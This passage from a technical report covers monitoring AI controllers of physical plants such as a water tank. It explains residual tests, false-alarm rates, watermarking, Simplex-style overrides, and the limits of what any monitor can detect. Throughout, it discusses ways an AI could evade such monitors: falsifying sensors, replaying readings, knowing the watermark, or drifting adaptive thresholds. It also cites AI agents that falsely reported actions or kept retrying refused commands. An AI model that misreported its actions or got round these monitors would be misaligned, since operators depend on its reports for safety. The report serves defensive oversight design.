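The testbed was a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. In one attack, a pump that doses acid kept running after it was commanded to stop, but sent back a message that it had stopped. Only the running sum detected this attack, which is the closest of the survey's experiments to an AI falsely reporting an action. In another experiment, the researchers falsified the level reading of a tank that overflows when the water is 30 cm above its normal maximum. They did this in 20 attacks that averaged 40 minutes each and stayed below the alarm limits. The single-reading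 test could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that false alarms were very frequent. The running sum prevented overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues considered that rate tolerable, but it amounts to about 3,100 false alarms a year from one tank. They estimated the rate from eight hours of normal operation, which would have produced only about three false alarms at that setting.

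For the second setting, they recorded over 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large water utility in the United States and inserted false readings afterwards. The running sum again limited the attacker more. They had no description of which commands affected which readings, so their models used only the readings. Adding a second signal that normally moves with the first improved the predictions and reduced the possible deviation.

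The third setting was a simulated power grid that had to stay within 0.5 Hz of its normal 60 Hz. Models that included the commands reduced the possible deviation about tenfold compared with models that used only readings. The grid stayed within its limits only when the researchers combined a model that included commands with a running sum. These comparisons covered cases with a false alarm every few minutes, so they show which method is better, but not that either is ready for a control room.

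Most of these attackers could falsify the sensor that the monitor relied on. An AI that cannot tamper with the observer's gauge has more difficulty staying unnoticed, because it must find actions that produce the expected readings and cannot fully predict disturbances such as changes in customer demand. Urbina and colleagues reached the same conclusion about attackers who control only the actuators.

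### Detectors that learn from data

Writing equations for a plant with hundreds of instruments takes a long time, so many researchers instead train a program on data from normal operation and treat any readings it predicts badly as suspicious. The program may be a neural network or an older statistical method that learns which readings usually vary together.

Results on standard data sets look excellent. For example, the small neural network in *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) missed only 108 of 13,495 abnormal sequences recorded on the Singapore testbed. Blakely's comparison suggests that such results may not carry over as well to a plant. He tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real sodium test loop with 143 instrument channels. He added the same kinds of disturbance to both, such as a drifting sensor or small changes disguised as an operator's adjustments, and allowed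 each detector to flag at most 0.1 percent of normal readings.

On the simulator, the best neural network caught at least 89 percent of the altered readings for two of the seven disturbances. On the real loop, no neural network caught more than 12 percent for any of the nine disturbances. The best conventional method caught practically all the altered readings for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and seven of the nine on the loop. However, for an artificial oscillation in the flow, it caught 100 percent on the simulator and only 6 percent on the loop. No detector caught a replay of old readings in either setting.

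The comparison somewhat favours the conventional methods, because Blakely compared the best of four of them with the best of two neural networks. The loop also ran almost entirely at steady state. There is little reason to buy a neural network for a tank that runs steadily, but he expects learned models to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

Detectors that wait for more evidence have the same trade-off as the running sum. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) tested a detector with memory on data from HAI, a testbed that combines real equipment with simulation. The detector gave few false alarms but caught only 57 percent of attacks on average, ranging from 35 to 80 percent in individual recordings. It was also slower to raise an alarm because it required the anomaly to persist.

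Live trials are rarer than tests on recordings. Almgren, Aoudi and colleagues (2018) describe the most informative one in *The Nuts and Bolts of Deploying Process-Level IDS in Industrial Control Systems*. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to the network of a Swedish paper factory for 75 days. They trained the detector on eight days of data, watched its scores for 15 days and set the alarm threshold slightly above the highest score. The detector gave no false alarms during the rest of the trial.

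That result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Even 60 days without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of one every 20 days. The detector monitored only one of more than 1,300 values on one machine, and the researchers had to ask factory staff which value to monitor. They did not test whether the detector would detect anything. Eight days of training also proved too short to cover one full cycle of the signal.

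*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a more recent deployment, in electricity production, where the main difficulty before the new system had instead been the number of alarms. The system ranks anomalies and sends experts a daily report of the most serious ones, which they say has made their work more manageable. Most of the remaining false positives come from conditions its training data did not cover. A daily report suits slow deterioration in a machine, but it would arrive far too late to stop a tank from overflowing.

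### False alarms when real events are rare

Suppose the observer checks the tank once a minute, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000. That sounds low, but a year contains 525,600 minutes, so it gives about 53 false alarms a year. If there is one real event a year and the observer catches it, the share of alarms that are real is

1 / (1 + 53),

or slightly under 2 percent. People who look only at the false-alarm rate tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

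Test data contain so many attacks that false alarms make up only a small share of all alarms. In the *Ti-iLSTM* test, 45 percent of the sequences were abnormal, and 97.5 percent of the alarms were correct. But the network flagged 342 of 16,496 normal sequences, or 2.1 percent. At one check a minute, that rate would produce 30 false alarms a day, and with one real event a year, only about one alarm in 10,900 would be real. *Ti-iLSTM* correctly argues that a single missed anomaly is more dangerous than a single false alarm, but operators who get 30 false alarms a day are likely to miss the real one.

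The number of false alarms depends on how often a detector decides as well as on its false alarm rate. Blakely calculates that a detector that decides every 30 seconds gives about three false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1 percent, and 29 at 1 percent. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of an LLM agent that monitors machinery, and warns that the figure would rise if the agent watched healthy machines for longer. For this reason, Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, which an operator can understand without knowing how often the detector decides.

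Fifty-three false alarms a year are about one a week. If each takes half an hour to investigate, they take up about 26 hours of staff time a year, which most plants could manage. The greater danger is that staff learn that the alarm is nearly always false. They may then respond slowly, or make it harder to trigger, as programmers did at Taum Sauk.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of instruments. Two hundred tests like the tank's would give 29 false alarms a day. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) treats the number of alarms and operators' response times as useful signs of how well control-room staff are coping. A plant owner could track both after installing an observer.

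The base rate of real events may be much higher for AI controllers than for intruders. False reports were common in Joo and Kim's live runs, for example. If the tank's AI made a false report once a week, there would be 52 real events a year alongside the 53 false alarms. About half the alarms would then be real, which would give operators good reason to take each one seriously.

This advantage shrinks as AI systems become more reliable. In the app tests described earlier, a newer OpenAI model made misleading reports about a ninth as often as an older one. The same improvement in the tank's controller would leave about six false reports a year, and only one alarm in ten would be real. A more reliable controller therefore needs an observer with fewer false alarms. Otherwise the operators, who will no longer expect false reports, will stop believing its alarms.

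### Setting the threshold

It is sensible to start with the harm that the owner wants to prevent. With the inlet fully open, the tank takes 50 minutes to fill to the float switch. The running sum detects an unmoved valve at the seventh reading, which leaves the operators 43 minutes before the water reaches the switch. If they need only 15 minutes, the owner could raise the limit to get fewer false alarms, though real ones would come later. The size of the residual is a poor guide to urgency, because a false claim that the inlet is closed produces a residual five times as large as a false claim of throttling, but the tank fills at the same speed in both cases.

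The next step is to run the test during normal operation and count the false alarms. Almgren and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest score so far, which leaves open how many days of normal operation are enough. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, answer a similar question for AI agents. A second model scores each step an agent takes so that the user can stop runs that are going wrong without stopping too many good ones. They take a set of successful runs, note the highest suspicion score in each, and place the threshold near the top of those maxima. Because the method uses each run's maximum, its guarantee holds however many steps a run has.

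The number of good runs it needs is at least

*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*),

where *α* is the share of good runs that may raise a false alarm and *δ* is now the accepted risk that the threshold fails to achieve this. Treating each day in the tank as a run, with both values at 5 percent, the owner needs 59 days of truthful reports. To limit false alarms to one day a year with the same confidence takes 1,092 days, or about three years. The 15 days in the paper factory would guarantee only that at most 18 percent of later days have a false alarm. All of these figures assume that the days are independent and that later days resemble earlier ones, which a change of season or product can easily upset.

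Shi and colleagues show that that assumption can fail badly. They examined five learned detectors on data from the Singapore testbed and set each threshold so that 1 percent of normal training readings would exceed it. On later normal readings, four detectors exceeded their thresholds 78 to 80 percent of the time, while the fifth did so 1.3 percent of the time. The false alarm rate therefore depended as much on the choice of detector as on the change in the plant.

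Recalculating the threshold from recent readings can fix this. For one of the four detectors, it reduced false positives to 3.3 percent while the detector still caught 71 percent of the readings taken during attacks. But one attack in the recordings lasts ten hours, and updates can cause readings from a long attack to be treated as normal. Scoring each reading against the previous 12 hours or so made three of the detectors much worse at separating attacks from normal operation. An AI that misreports steadily for days could have the same effect on an observer that adjusts itself. It is safer to have staff check the gauge against a measuring rod before approving each adjustment.

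Another common remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If false alarms at successive readings were independent, this would reduce the tank's false alarms from 53 a year to one in 190 years. In practice, a slipped gauge or a wrong outflow figure affects both checks, so the second adds little information. If false alarms remain too frequent at a threshold that would prevent harm, the owner needs a better gauge or model, such as a flow meter on the outlet to replace the assumed 0.4 m³ a minute.

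### Delays and clocks

A true report can leave a large residual if the observer compares it with measurements from the wrong time. Suppose the AI closes the inlet at 14:10 but reports the time as 14:08 because its clock is two minutes slow. The observer predicts that the level will fall by 4 cm a minute from 14:08. The level actually rises by 1 cm a minute until 14:10, so the observer finds a residual of 10 cm at that point and wrongly accuses the AI of dishonesty.

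The error is the clock difference multiplied by the change in the rate, here 2 minutes × 5 cm a minute = 10 cm. A difference of five seconds would produce an error of only 0.4 cm, which is within the running sum's allowance. While the rate is constant, even a large clock difference has no effect, so the two clocks can drift apart unnoticed until the AI next moves the valve.

Slow transmission has the same effect as a slow clock. In *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector*, Das, Werth and Morris (2025) had 12 simulated controllers at an oil terminal predict one another's sensor readings. Sharing the data took 13 milliseconds on average when the controllers were grouped in clusters, but 2.2 seconds when every controller was connected directly to every other. A 2.2-second delay would add less than 0.2 cm to a residual in the tank, but it could matter in a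 power grid, where Urbina and colleagues sampled ten times a second.

The plant itself also takes time to respond. On the Singapore testbed, the acidity of the water began to change 35 time steps after the acid pump started, but only 20 after it stopped, and Urbina and colleagues had to include both delays in their model. *SRLR* (2025) traces one of its detector's false alarms to a tank that had overflowed. The valve had closed, but the water level took a while to return to normal.

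A cruder solution is to ignore residuals for a few minutes after every command, which works if commands are rare. But if an AI issues a new set point every few minutes, as some refinery agents do, the observer would ignore residuals nearly all the time. In Joo and Kim's test chamber, where temperature responds over about three hours, even one command an hour would have the same result. A model that includes the delay avoids this problem because it predicts a small change at first and a larger one later.

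The observer should also use its own clock to record when each report arrives. If it accepts whatever time the AI states, the AI could choose the time that best fits its claim. A limit on how old a claim may be on arrival, such as one minute, removes most of that freedom and reveals a clock that has drifted too far.

Missing readings need their own alarm, because a residual cannot be calculated without a reading. In the paper factory, the data stopped for about 18 hours during maintenance. The device could not distinguish a stopped factory from a crash of its own software, so it restarted itself whenever it had received nothing for 30 minutes. This was harmless for a paper machine under maintenance, but the level in a tank can rise by 30 cm in 30 minutes.

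## What comparison cannot detect, and how extra sensors and test signals help

A residual test can detect an event only if the event changes a reading. Suppose the tank's AI reports that the inlet and outlet are both running at 0.4 m³ a minute and that the level is steady at 2.00 m. In fact the inlet is running at 0.5, and a cracked drain is leaking 0.1. The level is steady, so the observer's gauge still matches the report while 144 m³ of water leaks out each day.

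If *a* is the unreported inflow and *b* is the leak, the level changes each minute by

(0.4 + *a* − 0.4 − *b*) / 10 = (*a* − *b*) / 10 m.

The gauge responds only to the difference between *a* and *b*, so it gives the same reading whether both are 0.1 or both are zero. A more accurate gauge or additional gauges of the same kind would not help. But a flow meter on the inlet would show 0.5 m³ a minute, which would disprove the report. Because the level is steady, the observer could then work out that 0.5 m³ a minute is also leaving the tank, 0.1 more than the AI reported.

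Level control produces this result automatically. When the drain cracks, the level starts to fall, and an AI told to hold the level at 2.00 m opens the inlet until the inflow matches the loss. The amount of liquid the AI needs to keep the level steady is therefore better evidence of a leak than the level itself.

Control engineers call the state of a plant *observable* if only one state is compatible with the readings over time and the known commands. If we count *a* and *b* as part of the tank's state, a level gauge alone does not make that state observable. But a model can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. Suppose a second tank drains into this one, and each metre of depth in the upper tank adds 0.2 m³ a minute to the flow. If the lower tank rises by 1 cm a minute with an outflow of 0.4 m³ a minute, its inflow must be 0.5, so the upper tank is 2.5 m deep. A gauge on the upper tank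 cannot reveal the depth of the lower one, because nothing in the upper tank depends on that depth.

The table shows which instruments would contradict the AI's report of 0.4 in, 0.4 out and a steady level.

| What is really happening | Level gauge | Inlet flow meter | Outlet flow meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet runs at 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drain leaks 0.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Inlet runs at 0.5 and drain leaks 0.1 | No | Yes | No |
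| Outlet is partly blocked at 0.3 and drain leaks 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| A forgotten pipe adds 0.1 and drain leaks 0.1 | No | No | No |

In the last case, the owner would need a meter on the forgotten pipe or, if that pipe carries a different liquid, a sensor for another property, such as concentration.

### A limit on every monitor

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves a general version of this limit for linear models, treating leaks, failed pumps, faulty sensors and attacks alike as unknown inputs. An event is undetectable exactly when the plant could have produced the same readings in some normal condition. This holds for any monitor that relies on those readings, because a program must give the same answer whenever it receives the same data.

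Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that, within that limit, a monitor that follows readings over time detects more than one that checks each moment separately, and may need fewer sensors. For example, a single reading of a tank's level cannot reveal an open inlet, because any level between empty and full is possible, but two readings a minute apart can.

Finding the cause of an event is harder than detecting it. An inlet that runs 0.1 too high and an outlet that runs 0.1 too low both make the level rise by 1 cm a minute, so an observer with only a level gauge cannot tell them apart. This ambiguity arises because the errors cancel and leave no trace when the inlet and outlet both run 0.1 too high. In general, a monitor can always identify *k* faulty components only if every combination of faults in up to 2*k* components leaves a trace.

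A designer can use this result before buying any instruments by listing what might go wrong, working out which combinations would leave the readings unchanged, and adding a sensor that responds to them. With 50 possible faults, checking all 1,225 pairs is enough to identify a single fault, but identifying two simultaneous faults means checking 230,300 groups of four. For large plants, Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore also give conditions that depend only on which parts of the plant affect which others.

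The theorem covers events that leave no trace at all. Measurement noise can also hide events whose traces are merely small.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

So far we have assumed that all the instruments are right. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) considered an observer that does not know which sensors are giving false readings. They found that it can recover the true state despite any *s* false sensors if and only if the state would still be observable after removing any 2*s* sensors.

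The number is 2*s* because two explanations can each require a different set of *s* sensors to be false. Suppose one gauge shows 2.00 m, another shows 2.10 m, and at most one is false. Either the level is 2.00 m and the second gauge is false, or it is 2.10 m and the first is false. Both explanations require one false gauge, so the observer cannot choose between them. Removing two gauges would leave none, so the theorem's condition is not met. If a third gauge also shows 2.10 m, a level of 2.00 m would require two false gauges, more than the one allowed, so the level must be 2.10 m.

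| Level gauges | False gauges the observer can notice | False gauges it can correct for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

To notice that something is wrong, the observer needs one true gauge. To know the level, it needs a majority of true ones.

When sensors measure different things, counting them does not show whether some can replace others. A tank with two level gauges and two flow meters has four sensors, but if both gauges are removed, the level cannot be calculated from the flows alone. The flow meters can still settle some disputes between the gauges. If one gauge is steady and the other is rising by 1 cm a minute, an inflow of 0.5 and an outflow of 0.4 support the rising one. Using a model of the tank in this way, in place of another instrument, is called analytical redundancy. Urbina and colleagues contrast it with hardware redundancy,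 which means extra sensors or controllers. But if both gauges are steady and 10 cm apart, the flow readings fit either gauge equally well, and someone has to measure the level with a rod.

The guarantee requires the observer to know the plant's dynamics, because a wrong model can make accurate instruments appear to contradict one another. It also assumes that the set of false sensors stays the same throughout the readings the observer analyses.

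Fawzi and colleagues also assumed that true sensors are exact. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the approach to noisy measurements, from which an observer can recover the state only approximately. Suppose every true gauge is within 5 cm of the level, at most one of three gauges is false, and they show 2.00, 2.06 and 2.12 m. The lowest and highest cannot both be true, but the observer cannot identify which is false. The middle reading, however, always equals a true reading or lies between two of them, so the level must be between 2.01 and 2.11 m. The software at Taum Sauk used an average, which lacks this protection. If a broken gauge shows 0.30 m and the other two show 2.10 m, the average is 1.50 m, while the middle reading is still 2.10 m.

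The assumption most likely to fail is that only a limited number of sensors will give false readings. At Taum Sauk, a common-cause failure made all three gauges rise together, and no voting method could have recovered the true water level from their readings.

Calculating how many false sensors a large plant can tolerate is difficult, because the direct method may have to examine every subset of sensors. There are about a million subsets for 20 sensors and about 10⁴³ for the 143 channels of the sodium loop in Blakely's tests. Fawzi and colleagues offer a much faster way to estimate the plant's state, which minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. They also found a way to increase tolerance without adding sensors. If a local controller has trustworthy readings and can steer the whole plant, designers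 can usually choose its settings so that a remote observer can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors, which is just under half of them.

### Checking that readings are current

Old readings from a normal day fit a model of the plant as well as new ones do. None of the detectors Blakely tested caught a replay of old readings. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes the same problem on WADI, a scaled-down city water network, where a running-sum test that was receiving old data raised no alarm when water was diverted.

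The remedy, *physical watermarking*, resembles the earlier test in which operators requested extra inflow and watched the level. A device constantly adds a small random variation to the command, and a monitor checks that the readings respond as the model predicts. Ahmed and colleagues compare it to a challenge and response in computer security, where the correct answer changes each time. The owners of the guarded diamond could vary the vault's lighting at random and check that the camera picture changes with it.

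*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) gives the most complete theory of the method. Its basic test predicts each new reading twice, once with the added signal and once without it. Suppose the signal *e* typically varies the tank's inflow by 0.03 m³ a minute, which moves the level by 0.3 cm. The normal residual is also 0.3 cm, so its average square is 0.09 cm². The table shows the average squared residual for each prediction, assuming that the signal and the normal errors are unrelated.

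| Source of the readings | Prediction includes *e* | Prediction leaves out *e* |
|---|---|---|
| The tank, now | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| A recording from before the watermark began | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Yesterday's recording, with yesterday's watermark | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Only current readings produce the correct result in both columns. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) uses a closely related test, which checks that the residuals have their normal size and that they show no correlation with the watermark once the prediction includes it.

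Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, even if every sensor is false, readings that pass both tests indefinitely can distort the plant's apparent noise only by an amount that averages out to zero. The proof assumes that the actuators are honest and keep the test signal private. If the plant also settles on its own after a disturbance, the reported state must match the true state on average.

Liquid that enters the tank stays until something removes it, so the level does not settle by itself. A gauge that has slipped by 10 cm will therefore respond correctly to the watermark but still read 10 cm low, so the observer must also compare levels directly. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of readings. Real monitors use a limited window, and Porter and colleagues note that theory does not guarantee detection of false readings that last only a finite time.

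A watermark also cannot reveal the leak at the start of this section. If the inlet supplies an extra 0.1 m³ a minute and the drain loses the same amount, the level still responds to the signal as it should. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved more generally that adding a test signal does not change which events are undetectable in the worst case, although it does expose replayed readings. This is compatible with Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee because Pasqualetti and colleagues' result also covers changes to the plant itself, not just to its readings. For an owner who wants to detect hidden leaks, a flow meter is the better first purchase.

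### What a watermark costs

A watermark disturbs the plant, so control always gets somewhat worse. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) shows that this loss of performance is proportional to the watermark's variance. Halving the watermark's amplitude cuts the loss to a quarter but makes the plant's response harder to detect in the noise.

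The next table shows this trade-off for the tank. The observer estimates the fraction of the watermark that appears in the readings, which should be one if the readings are current and zero if someone recorded them earlier. It decides once the estimate is precise enough that the halfway point is three standard errors from both values. The last column assumes that the normal 0.3 cm variation is real movement of the liquid and that the AI corrects deviations in proportion to their size.

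| Typical variation in inflow (m³ a minute) | Time to decide from the level gauge | Increase in typical level deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 hours 24 minutes | 5 percent |
| 0.02 | 1 hour 21 minutes | 20 percent |
| 0.03 | 36 minutes | 41 percent |

With the inlet stuck at 0.5, the tank reaches its float switch in 50 minutes, so only the strongest of these signals would work in time. That signal would also cause about 20 false alarms a year at one decision every 36 minutes. An inlet flow meter with a normal error of 0.01 m³ a minute would work better because it responds to the signal directly. The observer could then use the weakest signal and still decide in 36 minutes, but the meter would not confirm that the level readings are current.

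Designers can also change the form of the signal so that it degrades control less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) simulated a process with two pumps and scored its control on a scale where lower is better. The score was 0.79 without a watermark and 1.04 with ordinary random noise as the watermark, an increase of 32 percent. A watermark based on time delays raised the score by only 10 percent, to 0.87, and allowed faster detection of replayed readings.

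Most of this theory assumes a linear plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) derives a limit on performance loss for nonlinear plants, such as a tank that drains by gravity.

### Trials on physical equipment

*Cyber-Security with Dynamic Watermarking for Process Control Systems*, by Kim, Ko and Kumar, describes the trial closest to this report's tank example, using two real tanks. A pump lifts water from a basin to an upper tank, and the water drains through a lower tank back to the basin. The controller varies the pump's voltage to hold the lower tank at a set level. When the researchers gave the controller simulated or old level readings, the tanks overflowed. With a watermark on the pump commands, the monitor detected both kinds of false reading and halted the process. The researchers' summary does not give detection times or false-alarm rates.

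Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, tested a watermark of varying strength on an electric motor of the kind used in 3D printers. A program trained by reinforcement learning keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and adjusts it as the detector's estimated probability of an attack rises. When the detector began receiving old position readings, that estimate reached 1 within five samples. In normal operation, the watermark's variance peaked at about a fifth of that of the smallest fixed watermark they had calculated with a standard offline method.

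This is good evidence that the method can work on real hardware, but the motor trial covered only one attack scenario, and a motor responds much faster than a tank. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 0.5 percent of normal samples would exceed it. At one test a minute, that would mean about seven false alarms a day. Their detector partly avoids this problem by combining successive results rather than relying on a single one.

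According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), researchers have also run dynamic watermarking on a real autonomous car. But some equipment is unsuitable. Ahmed and colleagues note that a valve that can only open or close fully cannot carry a small random variation. Slow processes such as Joo and Kim's test chamber are also difficult, because a test would need either a large signal or a long time.

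### Keeping the signal from the AI

The typical size of the random variations can be public, but the individual values must stay secret. A controller that knew them could calculate a healthy plant's response and report it without measuring anything. If the tank's AI generated its own test signal, a matching response in its reports would therefore not show that it had measured the tank. The observer has to add the signal after the command leaves the AI.

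In the tank, a separate device would receive the AI's command, add the random signal, send the total to the valve, and give the observer both numbers. The AI should have no access to the device's random-number generator or its records. The AI's valve-position sensor shows the command and the signal combined, so the owner could round the position the AI receives to steps much larger than the signal, or withhold it. The AI will still see the signal's effect on the level, mixed with ordinary noise, but Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee allows for that.

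It is sensible to tell the AI that small random movements are normal. Otherwise it may try to correct them or report a faulty valve.

The AI's reports must also be detailed enough to test. If the AI reports only every ten minutes that the level is "holding at 2.00 m", the observer cannot detect a response of 0.3 cm in those reports. The observer needs a reading every minute, to the nearest millimetre, in the form the AI received it.

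An observer with its own level gauge can check the AI's level reports without watermarking. Watermarking is more useful for the many sensors that an owner cannot afford to duplicate, because varying one valve may affect the readings of several instruments downstream. It can also confirm that the observer's own gauge is still responding.

But an observer that adds a signal moves the valve as well as measuring the tank, so a fault in the observer could disturb the plant. Aftabi and colleagues advise capping the signal at a safe strength. In the tank, a cap of 0.1 m³ a minute would allow nearly all the random variation. If the observer failed and added the full 0.1 m³ a minute continuously, and the AI did not correct it, the operators would still have 50 minutes before the level reached the float switch.

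## When the observer may intervene

Even an observer that only adds a test signal to the AI's commands moves the valve slightly. One that refuses commands or closes the inlet has a much larger effect on the plant, and it acts on readings that may be wrong. How much power to give the observer depends on how soon a fault would do harm, how reliably it can identify a fault, and whether the plant has a safe state.

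### Five levels of authority

The table runs from the least authority to the most.

| What the observer may do | Speed it needs | Confidence it needs | Safe state it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | None | Low, since a wrong entry costs only a reader's time | None |
| Alert a person | Enough to leave that person time to act | Moderate, since staff stop believing frequent false alarms | One that the person knows how to reach |
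| Refuse a command | The check must finish before the command takes effect | High, but only about that command | The setting already in force |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The switch must come while that controller can still recover the plant | High | A range of conditions that the simpler controller can maintain |
| Trip the plant | The shutdown must finish before the damage starts | Highest where stopping is costly or dangerous | A stopped state that stays safe |

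For the tank, an alert is usually enough because the running sum leaves operators 43 minutes to deal with a valve that has not moved.

Some physical systems leave no time for a person to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted "recover" over the radio, but the student could not respond. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

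A false report does not by itself justify a trip. For example, the AI might report a tank level of 2.00 m when the true level is 2.10 m. Both levels are safe, so stopping the tank would only interrupt production. The observer should log the difference and alert the operators, who can decide whether to take the AI off the plant. The observer should trip the plant if the level is dangerous, whatever the AI reports. Reports that people rely on for their own safety need stricter treatment. If a technician is about to climb into the tank because the AI says the inlet is closed, the observer should keep the hatch locked until its own instruments confirm it.

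### Refusing a command

Joo and Kim's safety layer provides the best record of an observer refusing an AI's commands on real equipment. It refused 25 of 61 commands. It checked, in order, the agent's permission, the permitted range, whether a person had recently made a change, and the plant's own limits on automated changes. Those limits cover the size and timing of each step, as well as the total change per hour and overall.

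| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Agent could not change the chilled-water set point in that run | 11 |
| Agent could not change the drying-rotor set point in that run | 3 |
| Agent could not change the fan set point in that run | 1 |
| Total change would exceed the cumulative limit | 9 |
| Step was too large | 1 |

The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which set point they could change or its limits, so the agents had to learn the rules by being refused. These 25 refusals therefore don't count as 25 averted accidents. The 11 chilled-water commands were reasonable, because the plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled-water set point together with the supply-air temperature. In one run, an agent tried to adjust the drying rotor, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity set point, which it was allowed to change.

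Another agent kept requesting temperature changes after it had used its total allowance of 3 °C. After five refusals in a row, the program ended the run and restored the original set point. This rule is sensible for any plant, because an AI that keeps sending a refused command has probably misunderstood its situation.

The layer's checks take little computation and need no model of the plant, but they hardly consider what state the plant is in. A small, permitted change can still be wrong, and refusing a change leaves the previous setting in force, which may be worse than the change. Suppose the tank is filling and the AI asks to close the inlet completely, from 0.5 m³ a minute to zero. A layer that limits each step to 0.1 m³ a minute would refuse, and the tank would keep filling. The owner should therefore exempt commands that move the plant towards its safe state.

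Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, account for the plant's state by simulating each command before sending it. LLM agents propose a way to recover from a fault, and ordinary software checks the proposal against the plant's interlocks, its operating limits and a simulation of the outcome. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. The deadline matters because a fault can get worse while the software rejects one plan after another. The researchers tested the design on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, so they have not shown that it works when the simulation does not match the plant.

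### Taking over before it is too late

Most designs that switch to a simpler controller follow the *Simplex architecture*. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it at Carnegie Mellon University for factories where people were afraid to update the control software, and described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). In one of their examples, a line manager refused an improved process because the last change to the code had stopped production. Under Simplex, the new software runs the plant, but a simple, well-tested controller can take over. *Run-time assurance* is the broader name for methods that check a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones.

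In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that nobody can prove correct and a proven slow one. They run the fast one and check that its output is in order, which is easy. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow one. The result is always correct and usually fast. With a physical plant, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but it is enough to know that the backup could still recover the plant afterwards.

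The switch has to come before the plant reaches its limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. For a vehicle with speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a*, the distance *d* to the wall is sufficient only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The states that satisfy this condition form the *recovery region*, which is smaller than the region where nothing has gone wrong yet.

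Suppose the tank's backup is a simple device that takes four minutes to close the inlet valve, and the level must stay below 2.5 m. In the worst case, the customer has just shut the outlet. The inflow falls steadily from 0.5 m³ a minute to zero as the valve closes, adding 1 m³, or 10 cm, so the backup must take over by 2.40 m. Since the level could rise 5 cm between the observer's once-a-minute gauge readings, the observer should switch to the backup as soon as a reading exceeds 2.35 m.

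For more complicated plants, engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance or have the observer check each command by simulation. Hobbs and colleagues describe the second method in three steps:

1. Predict the plant's state at the next reading if the AI's command goes through.
2. Simulate the backup taking over from that state.
3. Accept the command if the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely. Otherwise, switch to the backup now.

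Each accepted command leaves the plant in a state from which the backup can still recover it, so the observer can always reject the next command and use the backup instead. This holds whatever the AI does, so nobody has to verify the AI. However, the guarantee needs a correct model and a correct starting state. Sha and colleagues assume that the plant's state is observable. If the backup relies on the AI's jammed gauge, both will use a reading of 2.00 m when the tank is full.

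An observer can also change a command instead of replacing the controller. If the AI commands an inflow of 0.50 m³ a minute and the highest safe value is 0.42, the observer sends 0.42. This interferes less and avoids sudden jumps between controllers, but the observer usually has to solve an optimisation problem for every command, and the calculation may not finish in time.

### When the model is too optimistic

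In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path. Their software checked the main controller's command every 0.05 seconds. They reversed the main controller's steering to create a danger. In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as their safety analysis, looking one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit, although the largest deviation was 0.98 m.

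On the real robot, it failed badly. The table gives the largest deviation in any of nine combinations of backup controller and path curvature.

| How far ahead the software looked | Largest deviation on the real robot | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | In all nine combinations |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | Three in 129 interventions |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | None in 70 interventions |

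The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. The researchers compensated by making the system look further ahead, so that it switched earlier. But they found the right margin by trial and error, so it is supported by successful tests and no longer by a proof. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, so computing time was not an obstacle.

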